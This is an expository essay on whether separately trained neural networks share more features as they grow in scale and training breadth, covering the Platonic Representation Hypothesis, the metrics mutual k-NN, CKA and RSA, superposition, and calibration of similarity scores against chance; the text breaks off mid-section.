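# Whether the features shared between AI models increase with scale and breadth of training

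## What it would mean for the overlap between models to grow

Representational convergence is the tendency of separately trained neural networks to encode the same inputs in similar ways. Two image classifiers that start from different random weights often place the same photographs close together and the same ones far apart, and a similar pattern appears even between image models and language models. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this similarity grows as models get larger and train on more tasks, and that models are converging toward a shared statistical model of the world that produced the data. Other researchers have looked for individual neurons or learned features that recur across models, and have found rather few. These results conflict less than they seem to, because "overlap between models" can refer to at least three quantities,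 and one can rise while another falls.

### Representations, features and superposition

At each layer, a neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, the activations of that layer's neurons. This list is the model's representation of the input, and it defines a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. The coordinates in one model's space do not correspond to those in another's. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) gives the example of running one training algorithm twice on the same dataset. Because each run starts from random values, the vector for "cat" points in a different direction after each run. The two models can still agree on how "cat" relates to "kitten" and to "truck". Measures of alignment, the degree to which two models' representations of the same inputs agree, therefore mostly compare relations between inputs.

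A feature is a property of the input that a model encodes, usually as a direction in activation space. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) describe the representation of several features at once as the sum of their directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. They prefer to define a feature as a property to which any sufficiently large network will reliably devote a neuron, giving curve detectors in vision models as an example, but admit that this is slightly circular. The circularity would be a bigger problem here, because their definition makes recurrence across large models part of what "feature" means, while the looser definition given first leaves open whether larger models share more features.

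Counting neurons does not give the number of features, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated properties. Elhage and colleagues attribute this to superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. In their smallest demonstration, a network had two dimensions for five features of unequal importance. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, where each feature is usually absent, it kept four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. The stored features interfere with one another, but rare features seldom occur together, so the interference causes little error. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes this regime as having far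 fewer active features at any moment than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features.

So counting overlap requires choosing a unit first, either a single neuron or a single entry in a learned dictionary of directions. The usual dictionary comes from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rebuild activations from a few active entries out of many. How repeatable those entries are is a separate question. Expressing overlap as a fraction also requires a model's total number of features, which no one can read off its architecture.

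### Scores that need no list of features

Most of the evidence for convergence avoids the counting problem by scoring whole representations. Suppose models A and B process the same $n$ inputs. (For an image model and a language model, each "input" is a picture together with its caption.)

The score Huh and colleagues relied on is mutual k-NN. For each input $i$, take the $k$ inputs nearest to it in A's space, $S_A(i)$, and the $k$ nearest in B's space, $S_B(i)$, and average the overlap:

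$$m_{\mathrm{NN}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S_A(i)\cap S_B(i)|}{k}$$

The gallery is the set of inputs searched for neighbours. In a gallery of $n$ inputs, two models with nothing in common would still share a proportion $k/(n-1)$ of their $k$ nearest neighbours by chance, which is about 1% for ten neighbours in a gallery of 1,000. The measure counts only which inputs are among the $k$ nearest, ignoring their order and everything farther away. Huh and colleagues defend this focus on near neighbours by arguing that the precise similarity of unrelated things (an orange and Bill Gates, in their example) may not matter much.

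Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, takes in every pair of inputs. Put the activations into matrices $X$ and $Y$, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, and subtract each column's mean. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed the linear version for comparing networks:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

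Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Up to a constant, each entry of $Y^{\top}X$ is the covariance between one neuron in A and one in B. The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating either space or scaling it uniformly does not change the score, but stretching it along individual directions does. Kornblith and colleagues designed it this way because a score that ignores such stretching cannot in general distinguish between representations once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs.

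The same paper rewrites the formula in a way that shows what it weights. Let $u_i$ be the principal patterns of variation across the inputs in A, with variances proportional to $\lambda_i$, and let $v_j$ and $\mu_j$ be the same for B. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,\langle u_i,v_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}$$

Each match between a direction in A and a direction in B counts in proportion to the product of their variances. A matched direction with ten times the variance in both models counts a hundred times as much. (Small samples add a distortion of their own: *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that the standard estimator can read too high when the inputs are few, and model width matters as well.)

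Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, came from neuroscience. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, set out the procedure. Compute a distance $d(i,j)$ between the representations of every two inputs, commonly one minus their correlation or the ordinary Euclidean distance. Do this separately in each model, then correlate the two lists:

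$$\mathrm{RSA}=\rho\big(\{d_A(i,j)\}_{i<j},\ \{d_B(i,j)\}_{i<j}\big)$$

With 1,000 inputs, each list has 499,500 distances, one for each pair of inputs. Nili and colleagues recommend comparing the lists with a rank correlation, since there is seldom reason to expect the two sets of distances to be proportional. Every pair counts once, and most pairs in a varied collection are unrelated, so the result mainly reflects the coarse layout of the inputs. Linear CKA is closely related to RSA. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) says that both essentially compare two input-by-input similarity matrices. With Euclidean distances, RSA also gives more weight to the directions of largest variance, because those account for most of the distance between two inputs.

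### The convergent fraction and its direction

None of these scores is a proportion of features. For that one needs the convergent fraction, the share of one model's features that have a match in another model. With $F_A$ and $F_B$ for the two lists of features, $s$ for some measure of how alike two features are (say, the correlation of their activations over the same inputs) and $\tau$ for the threshold a match has to clear,

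$$C_\tau(A\to B)=\frac{\#\{f\in F_A:\ \max_{g\in F_B}s(f,g)\ge\tau\}}{\#F_A}$$

A stricter matching threshold can only lower the convergent fraction, so a figure is hard to use without its threshold. The direction of comparison matters just as much. Suppose a small model has 10,000 features, a large one has 100,000, and 8,000 features match one to one. The convergent fraction is then 80% of the small model's features but 8% of the large model's. The second figure could not exceed 10% even if every feature of the small model had a match in the large one. It could exceed 10% if several features were allowed to share one match, since a single "dog" feature in the small model might then count as the match for a dozen breed features in the large one, but the fraction would still depend on the direction of comparison.

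In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) use a directional measure of this sort for single neurons, dividing the number of matched neurons by the width of one chosen network. Comparing a small model with a large one therefore cannot by itself show whether the shared fraction grows with size. That requires comparing small models with each other and large models with each other.

### Three claims about growth

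"Models converge as they scale" can mean that the number of shared features grows (the count claim), that the fraction of features that are shared grows (the fraction claim), or that a similarity score such as mutual k-NN or CKA rises (the similarity claim). If larger models have more features in total, the fraction claim implies the count claim. No other implication between these claims holds in general, as two invented cases show.

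In the first case, two small models have 10,000 features each, of which 4,000 match, and two large models have 100,000 features each, of which 20,000 match. The number of shared features is five times higher in the large pair, but the convergent fraction is 20% instead of 40%, and each model has 80,000 unmatched features instead of 6,000. Someone compiling a dictionary of common features could truthfully report that the large models have more in common, even though four in five entries in a catalogue of one large model would be useless for the other.

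The second case concerns the similarity score. Let each model have 1,000 uncorrelated directions. Ten of them carry 90% of the variance, 9% apiece, and these ten are identical in the two models. The other 990 split the remaining 10% equally, about 0.0101% apiece, and are uncorrelated with everything in the other model. In the variance form of linear CKA, only the ten shared directions contribute to the numerator:

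$$10\times 0.09^2=0.081$$

The two models have the same variances, so the denominator is just the sum of squared variances over all 1,000 directions:

$$10\times 0.09^2+990\times\left(\frac{0.10}{990}\right)^2\approx 0.081+0.0000101=0.0810101$$

With ten of the 1,000 directions shared, CKA is 0.99988, while the convergent fraction is 1%. If 500 of the private directions also become shared, the convergent fraction rises to 51%, but CKA rises only to 0.99994. If all 1,000 directions had equal variance, CKA with ten shared would be 0.01, matching the convergent fraction. An older score, canonical correlation analysis, leaves out the variances, so its mean-squared form gives 0.01 with ten shared directions whether or not the variances are equal.

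Mutual k-NN would not obviously do better here. If the activations are roughly Gaussian, the 990 private directions add nearly the same amount to every squared distance, so they hardly change the ranking of neighbours.

Those numbers are extreme, but a similar pattern has appeared in real networks. Kornblith and colleagues trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and examined a late layer of 64 units. The two networks shared a subspace of about ten dimensions, mostly the ones with the largest variance. CKA is a poor way to estimate what proportion of features two models share, but it works well for the task they had in mind, which was matching layers between networks trained from different starts. They found the right layer 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, against 10.6% with the unweighted canonical correlation score.

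Similarity scores can also understate overlap, even when the convergent fraction is 100%. Yamins and Nayebi note that two networks may contain exactly the same features but different numbers of copies of each, and that RSA similarity between them can then be arbitrarily poor. CKA has the same weakness.

### The arguments for growth

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence, and they bear on the three claims quite differently.

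"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" argues that every training example and every objective constrains a model. Fewer representations are adequate for a whole set of tasks than for only some of them, so models trained on more tasks have fewer possible solutions. Cao and Yamins had earlier called this the contravariance principle. As a claim about the set of possible solutions, it is hard to dispute, because adding a task for networks of a given size can remove solutions but never add any.

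Training on more tasks eliminates some solutions, but it is less clear whether the remaining ones resemble each other. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026), a work on motor control, argues that a few very different solutions are more varied than many nearly identical ones. I think this objection is valid but limited. Extra tasks can raise the average distance between solutions if they eliminate the ones in the middle, but they cannot push the two most distant solutions further apart.

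Yamins and Nayebi supply a version with a number in it. Suppose two networks' representations already agree, up to a linear map and a shift, at two adjacent layers. The usual neuron passes positive signals on and blocks negative ones, so its response has a kink at the point where it switches on. A linear map can neither create nor remove a kink, and so every kink in one network that matters downstream must coincide with a kink in the other. Let $m$ be the smallest number of such working neurons with which the layer can still solve the task, and $d$ the layer's width. Then

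$$\text{matched fraction}\ \ge\ \frac{m}{d}$$

The theorem guarantees a count of $m$ and a fraction of $m/d$. If a task needs 4,000 neurons in a layer of 10,000, and a harder task needs 20,000 in a layer of 100,000, the guaranteed count rises fivefold while the guaranteed fraction halves, as in the first invented case. These are lower bounds, which real networks may exceed. The same paper has a stronger theorem, in which agreement at the last layer implies agreement at the earlier ones. It covers only minimal networks, which have no redundant units, and Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether real networks qualify. For models of fixed size, then, the task argument supports all three claims as training broadens. If models grow along with the tasks, it supports the count claim, but the fraction claim depends on whether the number of neurons the tasks need grows faster than the layer.

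The capacity argument concerns model size alone. Suppose a best possible representation exists for the usual training objectives. Two small models may both fall short of it and settle on different compromises, whereas two large ones can get close to it and therefore to each other. Similarity should then rise with size even when the tasks stay the same, and the number of shared features should rise until the models contain every feature of that best representation. The argument implies nothing about the fraction of features that are shared unless large models contain little else. Huh and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the argument, which is that two models can compute the same outputs on the training data using different internal representations.

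To fill this gap, Huh and colleagues argue that deep networks tend towards simple fits, partly because of explicit penalties such as weight decay and partly without any, and they suppose that this tendency strengthens with size. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) gives some evidence of the effect in small systems, reporting that networks trained on one neuroscience-style task can collapse to effectively the same minimal solution. It also cites cases in which networks with different architectures have dissimilar representations but the same underlying dynamics, so a low similarity score does not rule out a shared solution. The simplicity argument is the only argument for growth that directly supports the claim that the shared fraction of features increases. If training discards whatever the tasks do not need, features unique to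 one model disappear and the shared fraction approaches 100% at any width.

### The surplus-capacity argument

The argument against growth is that a model may have more capacity than its tasks constrain, and each model can use the rest differently. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analyzed this for the simplest network with a hidden layer, which computes $W_2W_1x$ from an input $x$. Replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix $Q$, changes the hidden representation from $W_1x$ to $QW_1x$ but leaves the output the same. The hidden layer can also carry information irrelevant to the task, as long as the output weights cancel it. As a demonstration, Braun and colleagues chose weights that solved the task perfectly while arranging the hidden representations of a set of items in the shape of an elephant.

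*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis to nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. The changes it studies, which preserve the network's function, all amount to adding, duplicating or rescaling features. The paper splits the matrix of similarities between inputs into an essential part, from features the function needs, and an auxiliary part, from features whose effects on the output cancel. The simplest auxiliary feature is a neuron that responds to inputs but has output weights of zero, so it doesn't affect the output.

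As the network gets wider and the function stays fixed, the range of RSA scores it could have against a given reference widens, up to a limit that does not depend on the function. That limit is typically the whole range from −1 to 1 when the inputs have at least about as many dimensions as there are test inputs. For 100 test inputs, 4,949 neurons beyond the minimum are enough to reach the limit. Theiss and colleagues use this to challenge the task argument, by arguing that the space of implementations need not narrow if model size grows with task complexity, as they think it arguably does in practice.

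These theorems describe what networks could do, but training may select only a small part of that range, and both papers identify rules that would narrow it this way. Under the conditions Theiss and colleagues state, the weights that compute a given function with the smallest total squared size all yield the same geometry, whatever the network's width, and the auxiliary part vanishes. Braun and colleagues found that robustness to noise in the weights also ties the representation to the task, but robustness to noise in the inputs and good generalisation do not. The simplicity argument and the surplus-capacity argument therefore differ on the empirical question of how thoroughly ordinary training removes what the tasks do not require.

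If it removes few private features, the count of shared features can still rise, since every competent model needs the essential ones. The fraction of features that are shared falls whenever capacity grows beyond what the tasks require. CKA, the similarity score, stays close to 1 if the private features have little variance, as in the second invented case, and drops if they have a lot.

Superposition complicates the idea of a surplus. The toy network of Elhage and colleagues had too little room for every feature, and it dropped the least important ones first. If large language models are also short of room, two of them trained on similar data would store features in roughly the same order of importance, and extra capacity would let each store less important ones. They would agree on the most important features. But many rare features are about equally useful, so a model's random initialization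 or its particular sample of data might determine which of those it stores. The number of shared features would then keep rising with size, and the fraction shared would depend on what proportion of each model's features are these rare ones.

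## The 2024 finding that better models agree more

### Wider networks on a single task

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) reported a link between model size and similarity in small image classifiers several years before the Platonic hypothesis, in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 at thirteen widths, from a quarter to seven times a standard size, with five networks at each width starting from different random weights. They compared the networks at each width using a version of canonical correlation that gives more weight to directions accounting for more of a layer's activity. The wider networks were much more alike, and the distance between networks had a correlation of −0.96 with test accuracy. To keep layer size from driving the result, they compared only 128 randomly chosen filters from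 each final layer, the total number in that layer of the narrowest network. They argued that any remaining bias should make the wide networks look less alike.

Kornblith and colleagues found the same trend with CKA, which approached 1 as width grew and levelled off sooner in early layers than in late ones. However, networks were generally more similar to others of their own width than to the widest. This fits poorly with the idea that small models scatter around a best representation that large ones reach. If they did, a narrow network should resemble the widest network more than it resembles another narrow one, because only one of the two would deviate from the best representation.

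Networks that performed well could still have different representations. Morcos and colleagues also trained 200 networks with the same design but different learning rates. The representations fell into five clusters according to learning rate, although all the networks reached similar training loss and many had similar test accuracy.

### Seventy-eight vision models

Those width experiments kept the dataset and task fixed. Huh and colleagues asked whether models that differ in architecture, objective and training data also become more alike as they improve. Their position paper surveys earlier results and adds two main experiments.

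The first experiment compares 78 vision models. Seventeen are vision transformers, ranging in size from "tiny" to "giant", with training objectives that include classifying photographs, filling in hidden parts of an image and matching images to captions. Another 60 are convolutional networks (49 ResNet-18s and 11 larger ResNet-50s) trained contrastively, meaning they were trained to represent related images similarly and other images differently. The last is a ResNet-50 with random weights.

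Huh and colleagues graded the models on the 19 classification tasks of the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark (VTAB), which mixes ordinary photographs with specialized and structured images. For each task, they fitted a linear classifier to each model's representation. A model counted as solving a task if it reached at least 80% of the best score among the 78 models. They grouped the models by how many tasks they solved and averaged the mutual k-NN scores within each group, using ten neighbours and 1,000 photographs from Places-365, a collection of scenes.

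Huh and colleagues found that models which solved more tasks tended to agree more with each other, while the weak models varied more.

This is decent evidence that more competent models agree more, even when the models are quite different, but it doesn't isolate the effect of size. The 60 contrastive networks come in only two sizes and differ mostly in their training data. Fifty-six of them learned from image collections used in two earlier studies of unusual training data, and many of those collections were synthetic. Two such networks may transfer badly because their training images looked nothing like photographs, and they may disagree because they learned from very different images. The strong models may agree partly because they learned from similar photographs.

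The experiment doesn't isolate breadth of training either. The number of VTAB tasks a model solves measures how useful its representation is, and a model trained on a single objective can solve many of them.

### Language models against vision models

The second experiment is better known because it compares models that never receive the same kind of input. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models, and measured mutual k-NN with ten neighbours. A high score means that images close together in the vision model tend to have captions close together in the language model.

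You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, used the same image–caption pairs with 12 language models and 17 vision models, which makes 204 pairings of a language model with a vision model. The language models came from three families, BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA. The vision models were all transformers, with various sizes and training objectives.

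To score each pairing of a language model with a vision model, Huh and colleagues averaged the language model's activations over all the tokens of a caption and took the vision model's class token, a position that gathers information about the whole image. They then compared layers of one model with layers of the other and kept the highest score. Keeping the highest of many scores inflates the result, and deeper models have more layer pairs to choose from. Using only the caption's last token, instead of the average, gave no strong signal. Prompting the language model to describe the image and then taking the last token gave a trend similar to averaging, with slightly lower scores.

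Huh and colleagues scored the language models by how well they predicted about four million tokens of web text. Alignment with the vision models rose roughly linearly with this score. According to course notes from the Bau Lab, the smallest BLOOM model, with 0.56 billion parameters, had the worst language score and the lowest alignment with DINOv2, a vision model trained without captions, while LLaMA with 65 billion parameters had the best score and the highest alignment. Better vision models also aligned more closely with the language models.

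CLIP, a family of vision models trained to match images with captions, had the highest alignment scores with language models, as expected from that training. Its scores fell after further training on image classification. The network's size did not change, so the training objective must affect the score independently of scale.

Huh and colleagues also tested whether language models that align more closely with DINOv2 do better at other language tasks, adding newer models such as Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, performance rose linearly with alignment. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, performance stayed low and then rose steeply among the best-aligned models. The GSM8K result may not hold for other models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) found no significant relation between GSM8K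 scores and alignment in a later set of 21 language models.

### How much agreement a score of 0.16 represents

The scores in the language–vision comparison reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, meaning that the best pairings shared an average of 1.6 of an input's ten nearest neighbours. Chance alone would give about 0.1 shared neighbours, so the agreement is real. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026), which follows the 2024 procedure, reports scores between 0.09 and 0.16 for pretrained language models against DINOv2. The difference between the lowest and highest of these scores is less than one shared neighbour per input.

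Huh and colleagues left open whether a score of 0.16 indicates strong alignment, with noise making up the rest, or poor alignment, with major differences left to explain. A score of 1 is probably the wrong comparison, since Herbst and colleagues found that even two good models that take the same type of input score only about 0.5 on these data. The best language–vision pairs reach about a third of that.

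This evidence can directly support only one of the three claims about growth, the similarity claim. Neither experiment lists any model's features, so neither gives a count of shared features or a convergent fraction. The similarity score can also rise with little increase in shared content, as a made-up example shows.

Suppose two models sort the 1,024 inputs into the same 16 equal groups and agree on nothing else. Each input then has 63 companions in its group, and each model picks its ten nearest neighbours from among them in its own unrelated way. The expected score is

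$$m_{\mathrm{NN}}=\frac{10}{63}\approx 0.159$$

Sixteen groups require only four yes-or-no features, such as whether the picture shows a person or was taken outdoors. With three shared features, there would be eight groups of 128, and the score would be 10/127, or about 0.079. Adding one more shared feature is therefore enough to cover the range from 0.09 to 0.16. As in the earlier example with ten shared directions, thousands of weak private features in each model would hardly change the score.

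Real models surely don't agree in this all-or-nothing way, and they may share far more than four features. We can't tell how many from the score alone. The score also depends on the set of inputs. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that, for a fixed number of neighbours, the score falls as the set grows.

### Information that only one model receives

One would expect a low ceiling if images and captions carry different information, which is the first limitation that Huh and colleagues discuss. Words may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and no picture clearly conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech." Their project page adds that a language model cannot learn from the word "apple" whether the fruit is red or green, but an image can show this.

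The limitation matters for their theory as well as for the score. They imagine a world of discrete events, each of which produces an observation, such as an image or a description. A model learns to distinguish observations that occur close together in time from pairs drawn at random. In the best solution, the inner product of two representations equals, up to a constant, the pointwise mutual information of the two observations:

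$$\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

This quantity is large when $a$ and $b$ occur together more often than chance would predict. If every event has exactly one image and exactly one description, two images occur together exactly as often as their matching descriptions, so the image model and the language model arrive at the same similarities. The proof doesn't apply when a caption fits many different pictures, because images and descriptions no longer match one-to-one.

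"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" includes a small test of the idea using colours. The paper derives similarities between colours from how often pixels of each colour appear near each other in CIFAR-10 images, and compares the resulting arrangement with those from two language models' representations of colour words. The image-based and language-based arrangements all resemble the arrangement of colours in human perception. However, colour is a favourable case, since people name colours by looking at them.

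Huh and colleagues suggest a weaker hypothesis for inputs that do not match one to one, that two models should align only up to a limit set by the information their inputs share and by each model's capacity. To test this, they had a language model shorten detailed image descriptions to various lengths. Alignment, averaged over all their vision and language models, rose with caption length. Herbst and colleagues add that language-model skill also correlates more strongly with alignment when captions are informative, at 0.66 for detailed human-written descriptions against 0.46 for the Wikipedia captions. So part of alignment's gap below 1 comes from the captions rather than the models. Neither result shows how much of the gap would remain if the text described everything in the picture.

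Huh and colleagues also concede that some kinds of models may not converge. Robotics has no standard way of representing the state of the world, partly because slow and expensive hardware limits the training data. Specialized systems may never converge, since predicting protein structures might have little in common with keeping a car in its lane, and a system may do well at a narrow task by using shortcuts unrelated to a general picture of the world.

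"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also suggests that models may agree because their builders make similar choices. Researchers often aim for humanlike systems and favour designs that run well on existing chips. The language–vision experiment cannot rule this out, because the models on both sides are transformers. The 78 vision models vary somewhat more, but they include only transformers and one family of convolutional networks.

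### The weak trend with CKA

Huh and colleagues concede in an appendix that they first tried to measure alignment with CKA and saw only a very weak trend, even between models with the same type of input. They then switched to mutual k-NN. Of their concessions, this one most weakens the case for a broad reading of the finding.

They also built a measure that moves gradually from one score to the other. Let $\bar K_{ij}$ be the similarity of inputs $i$ and $j$ in one model, after centering, and $\bar L_{ij}$ the same in the other. The new measure starts from the sum

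$$\sum_i\sum_j \alpha_k(i,j)\,\bar K_{ij}\,\bar L_{ij}$$

where $\alpha_k(i,j)$ is 1 if $j$ is among the $k$ nearest neighbours of $i$ in both models, and 0 otherwise. When $k$ takes in every input, the sum is the numerator of CKA. When $k$ is small, only close neighbours count, and replacing each product of similarities with 1 leaves a plain count of shared neighbours, which is mutual k-NN before division by $nk$. As Huh and colleagues reduced $k$, the upward trend with language-model quality became clearer. They divided the scores by their standard deviation before comparing them, so this shows how consistent the trend is at each $k$ but not how large.

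This gives a reason why the two metrics disagree, and it narrows the result. More competent models agree more about which inputs are close neighbours, but there is much less sign that they agree more about the overall layout. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) make the same point in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, where they say the 2024 link between performance and similarity holds only for neighbour overlap. Huh and colleagues found that most metrics ranked pairs of vision models in much the same order. Metrics that do so can still differ on whether similarity rises with competence, because pairs of models also differ in many other ways.

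The weak result is surprising given the earlier CIFAR-10 result, in which CKA rose towards 1 as networks got wider. Those networks had the same training data and task, which may explain some of the difference. Width itself may also raise the score. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* attributes most of the reported growth in CKA-like measures to the width and depth of the models.

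## Correcting similarity scores for model width and depth

Two models that have nothing in common can still get a high CKA score, and this chance score tends to rise with model size. Researchers therefore have to subtract it before they can treat a rising CKA score as evidence of convergence. Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić made this correction for image and language models in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Most of the growth in CKA disappeared, but the growth in neighbour overlap remained.

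### Chance agreement and width

Suppose two unrelated models each assign $d$ random numbers to every one of $n$ inputs. The true covariance between any neuron in one model and any neuron in the other is zero, but the covariance measured on a finite sample is slightly off. CKA squares these errors before adding them up, so they accumulate instead of cancelling. For widths $d_x$ and $d_y$, with independent neurons of unit variance, Gröger and colleagues show that the expected sum of squared covariances is

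$$\frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}$$

CKA then divides by each model's similarity to itself. If both models have width $d$, the chance score comes to about

$$\frac{d}{d+n-1}$$

which is of order $d/n$ when the models are narrow relative to the number of inputs. With 1,024 inputs, this gives 0.43 at a width of 768 and 0.80 at a width of 4,096.

Width can inflate the similarity score of two unrelated models because random vectors in a space with many dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other. In both models, each input then resembles itself and almost nothing else, so the pattern of similarities between inputs is nearly the same. Width can also inflate the score of models that are partly similar. Gröger and colleagues prove this for two random representations that share part of their signal. The true CKA between the representations is below 1, but the measured score approaches 1 as width grows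 and the number of inputs stays fixed.

Mutual k-NN doesn't have this problem, because its chance level of $k/(n-1)$, about 0.0098 in the 2024 comparison, doesn't depend on $d$.

Real networks don't spread their variance evenly, so a layer's width can be a poor guide to its chance score. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give an exact formula for the average CKA over all shufflings of the inputs:

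$$\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_A\,\mathrm{PR}_B}}{n-1},\qquad \mathrm{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

The participation ratio (PR) measures a layer's effective number of dimensions. A layer with variance spread equally over 1,000 directions has a PR of 1,000. In the earlier invented example, where ten of 1,000 directions carried 90% of the variance, the PR is only 12.3. Two models with such layers would have a chance CKA of about 0.012 on 1,024 inputs, despite their width.

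Wider models tend to have higher baselines in practice. Gröger and colleagues compared pairs of vision models within two families on the same 1,024 images, and the score needed to beat chance had a correlation of 0.88 with the pair's combined width.

### Searching for the best pair of layers

Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, so taking the score of the best pair, as Huh and colleagues also did, can make unrelated models score higher. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, and two 48-layer models have 2,304.

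If the chance scores have mean $\mu$ and a spread of at most $\sigma$, then for $M$ pairs of layers and some constant $C$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{highest score}]\le\mu+C\sigma\sqrt{\ln M}$$

This bound grows slowly. Going from 144 pairs to 2,304 raises its second term by only a quarter. Gröger and colleagues confirmed in simulations that the highest CKA score rises with the number of layers. Their made-up models had between 2 and 128 layers, each filled with independent random numbers.

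Layers of a real network are far from independent, though, and the number of pairs seems to matter very little. Across 136 pairings of a vision model with a language model, Shi and colleagues found that the highest chance score exceeded the average chance score of the layer pair with the highest baseline by just 0.00006. A deep model can still look more similar by chance, but mainly because one of its layers has a high effective dimension.

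### Calibration against shuffled inputs

Gröger and colleagues propose a correction, null calibration, that handles both problems without a separate formula for each metric. For a comparison that keeps the best pair of layers, it works as follows.

1. Score every pair of layers and keep the highest score, $T_{\mathrm{obs}}$.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one model, so that each picture goes with some other picture's caption. Apply the same shuffle to all of that model's layers, score every pair of layers again and keep the highest score. Repeat this a few hundred times.
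3. Sort the real score together with the shuffled ones, and take as the threshold $\tau$ the value that leaves only the top 5% above it. With 500 shuffles, this is the 476th of 501 scores.
4. Rescale the real score, using the metric's maximum possible value $s_{\max}$, which is usually 1:

$$T_{\mathrm{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{T_{\mathrm{obs}}-\tau}{s_{\max}-\tau},\,0\right)$$

Shuffling destroys only the correspondence between the two models and leaves each model's own representations unchanged, including their width and variances. A score at or below the threshold becomes 0, and a perfect score stays at 1. Step 2 has to repeat the search over layers because calibrating each pair of layers separately and then picking the best one inflates the score again.

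For example, suppose CKA rises from 0.30 for two small models to 0.40 for two large ones, while the threshold rises from 0.15 to 0.30. The calibrated score then falls from 0.18 to 0.14. With a threshold near 0.01, calibration only lowers a mutual k-NN score from 0.16 to 0.15.

In simulations, the procedure reported similarity between unrelated representations no more than 5% of the time, as intended, and it readily detected shared signals that were reasonably strong. But it corrects only for chance. In the example with ten shared directions out of 1,000, CKA is still above 0.999 after calibration, although the convergent fraction is 1%.

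### The re-analysis of language and vision models

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to the 2024 comparison of language models with vision models, using the same 1,024 captioned images and 204 model pairs. The models' widths ranged from 0.19 to 8 times the number of inputs. If variance were spread evenly, the CKA expected by chance would rise from 0.16 to 0.89 over that range.

For each metric, the similarity score was correlated with the language model's rank in language ability. The table also includes Procrustes similarity and unbiased CKA. Procrustes similarity rotates one model's points to fit the other's as closely as possible, then measures the remaining gap. Unbiased CKA uses an estimator designed to remove the inflation caused by finite samples.

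| Metric | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---:|---:|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual k-NN, 10 neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual k-NN, 100 neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The Procrustes figures cover only 48 pairings, all with DINOv2 vision models, because the metric is expensive to calibrate.

The contrast is striking, but at 0.45 the CKA trend has largely rather than completely disappeared. The 204 pairings also reuse the same 12 language models, so they provide much less evidence about the effect of language-model size than 204 independent pairings would.

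Global similarity remained after calibration, with all 204 pairings scoring significantly above chance on both CKA and mutual k-NN. Image and language models therefore share some of their overall layout, but calibration weakened the evidence that they share more of it as they improve.

Huh and colleagues based their case on neighbour overlap, which the correction left almost unchanged. The correction mainly affects later work that used global metrics, and broad readings of the original claim. Huh and colleagues reported only a very weak trend with CKA, whereas Gröger and colleagues found an uncalibrated correlation of 0.86. A correlation does not measure how steep a trend is, which may explain some of the difference.

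The trend in neighbour overlap was clearest for small neighbourhoods. With 100 neighbours, the larger models' scores levelled off even before calibration. (Ten neighbours out of 1,024 inputs is already a coarse neighbourhood, an objection that *Back into Plato's Cave* takes up.)

Gröger and colleagues found a similar result for video when they compared the language models with four sizes of VideoMAE, a video model trained to fill in hidden parts of clips, on 1,024 captioned videos. Calibrated CKA showed no trend with model capacity. Mutual k-NN rose with language-model capacity for the two larger video models but not for the smaller ones. The smaller ones seem to have been too weak for a better language model to make much difference.

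### Which inputs are close, and how close

Mutual k-NN ignores distances, so it can't show whether models agree on how far apart near neighbours are. To test this, Gröger and colleagues used a version of CKA in which the similarity of two inputs falls off with the distance $r$ between them:

$$e^{-r^2/2\sigma^2}$$

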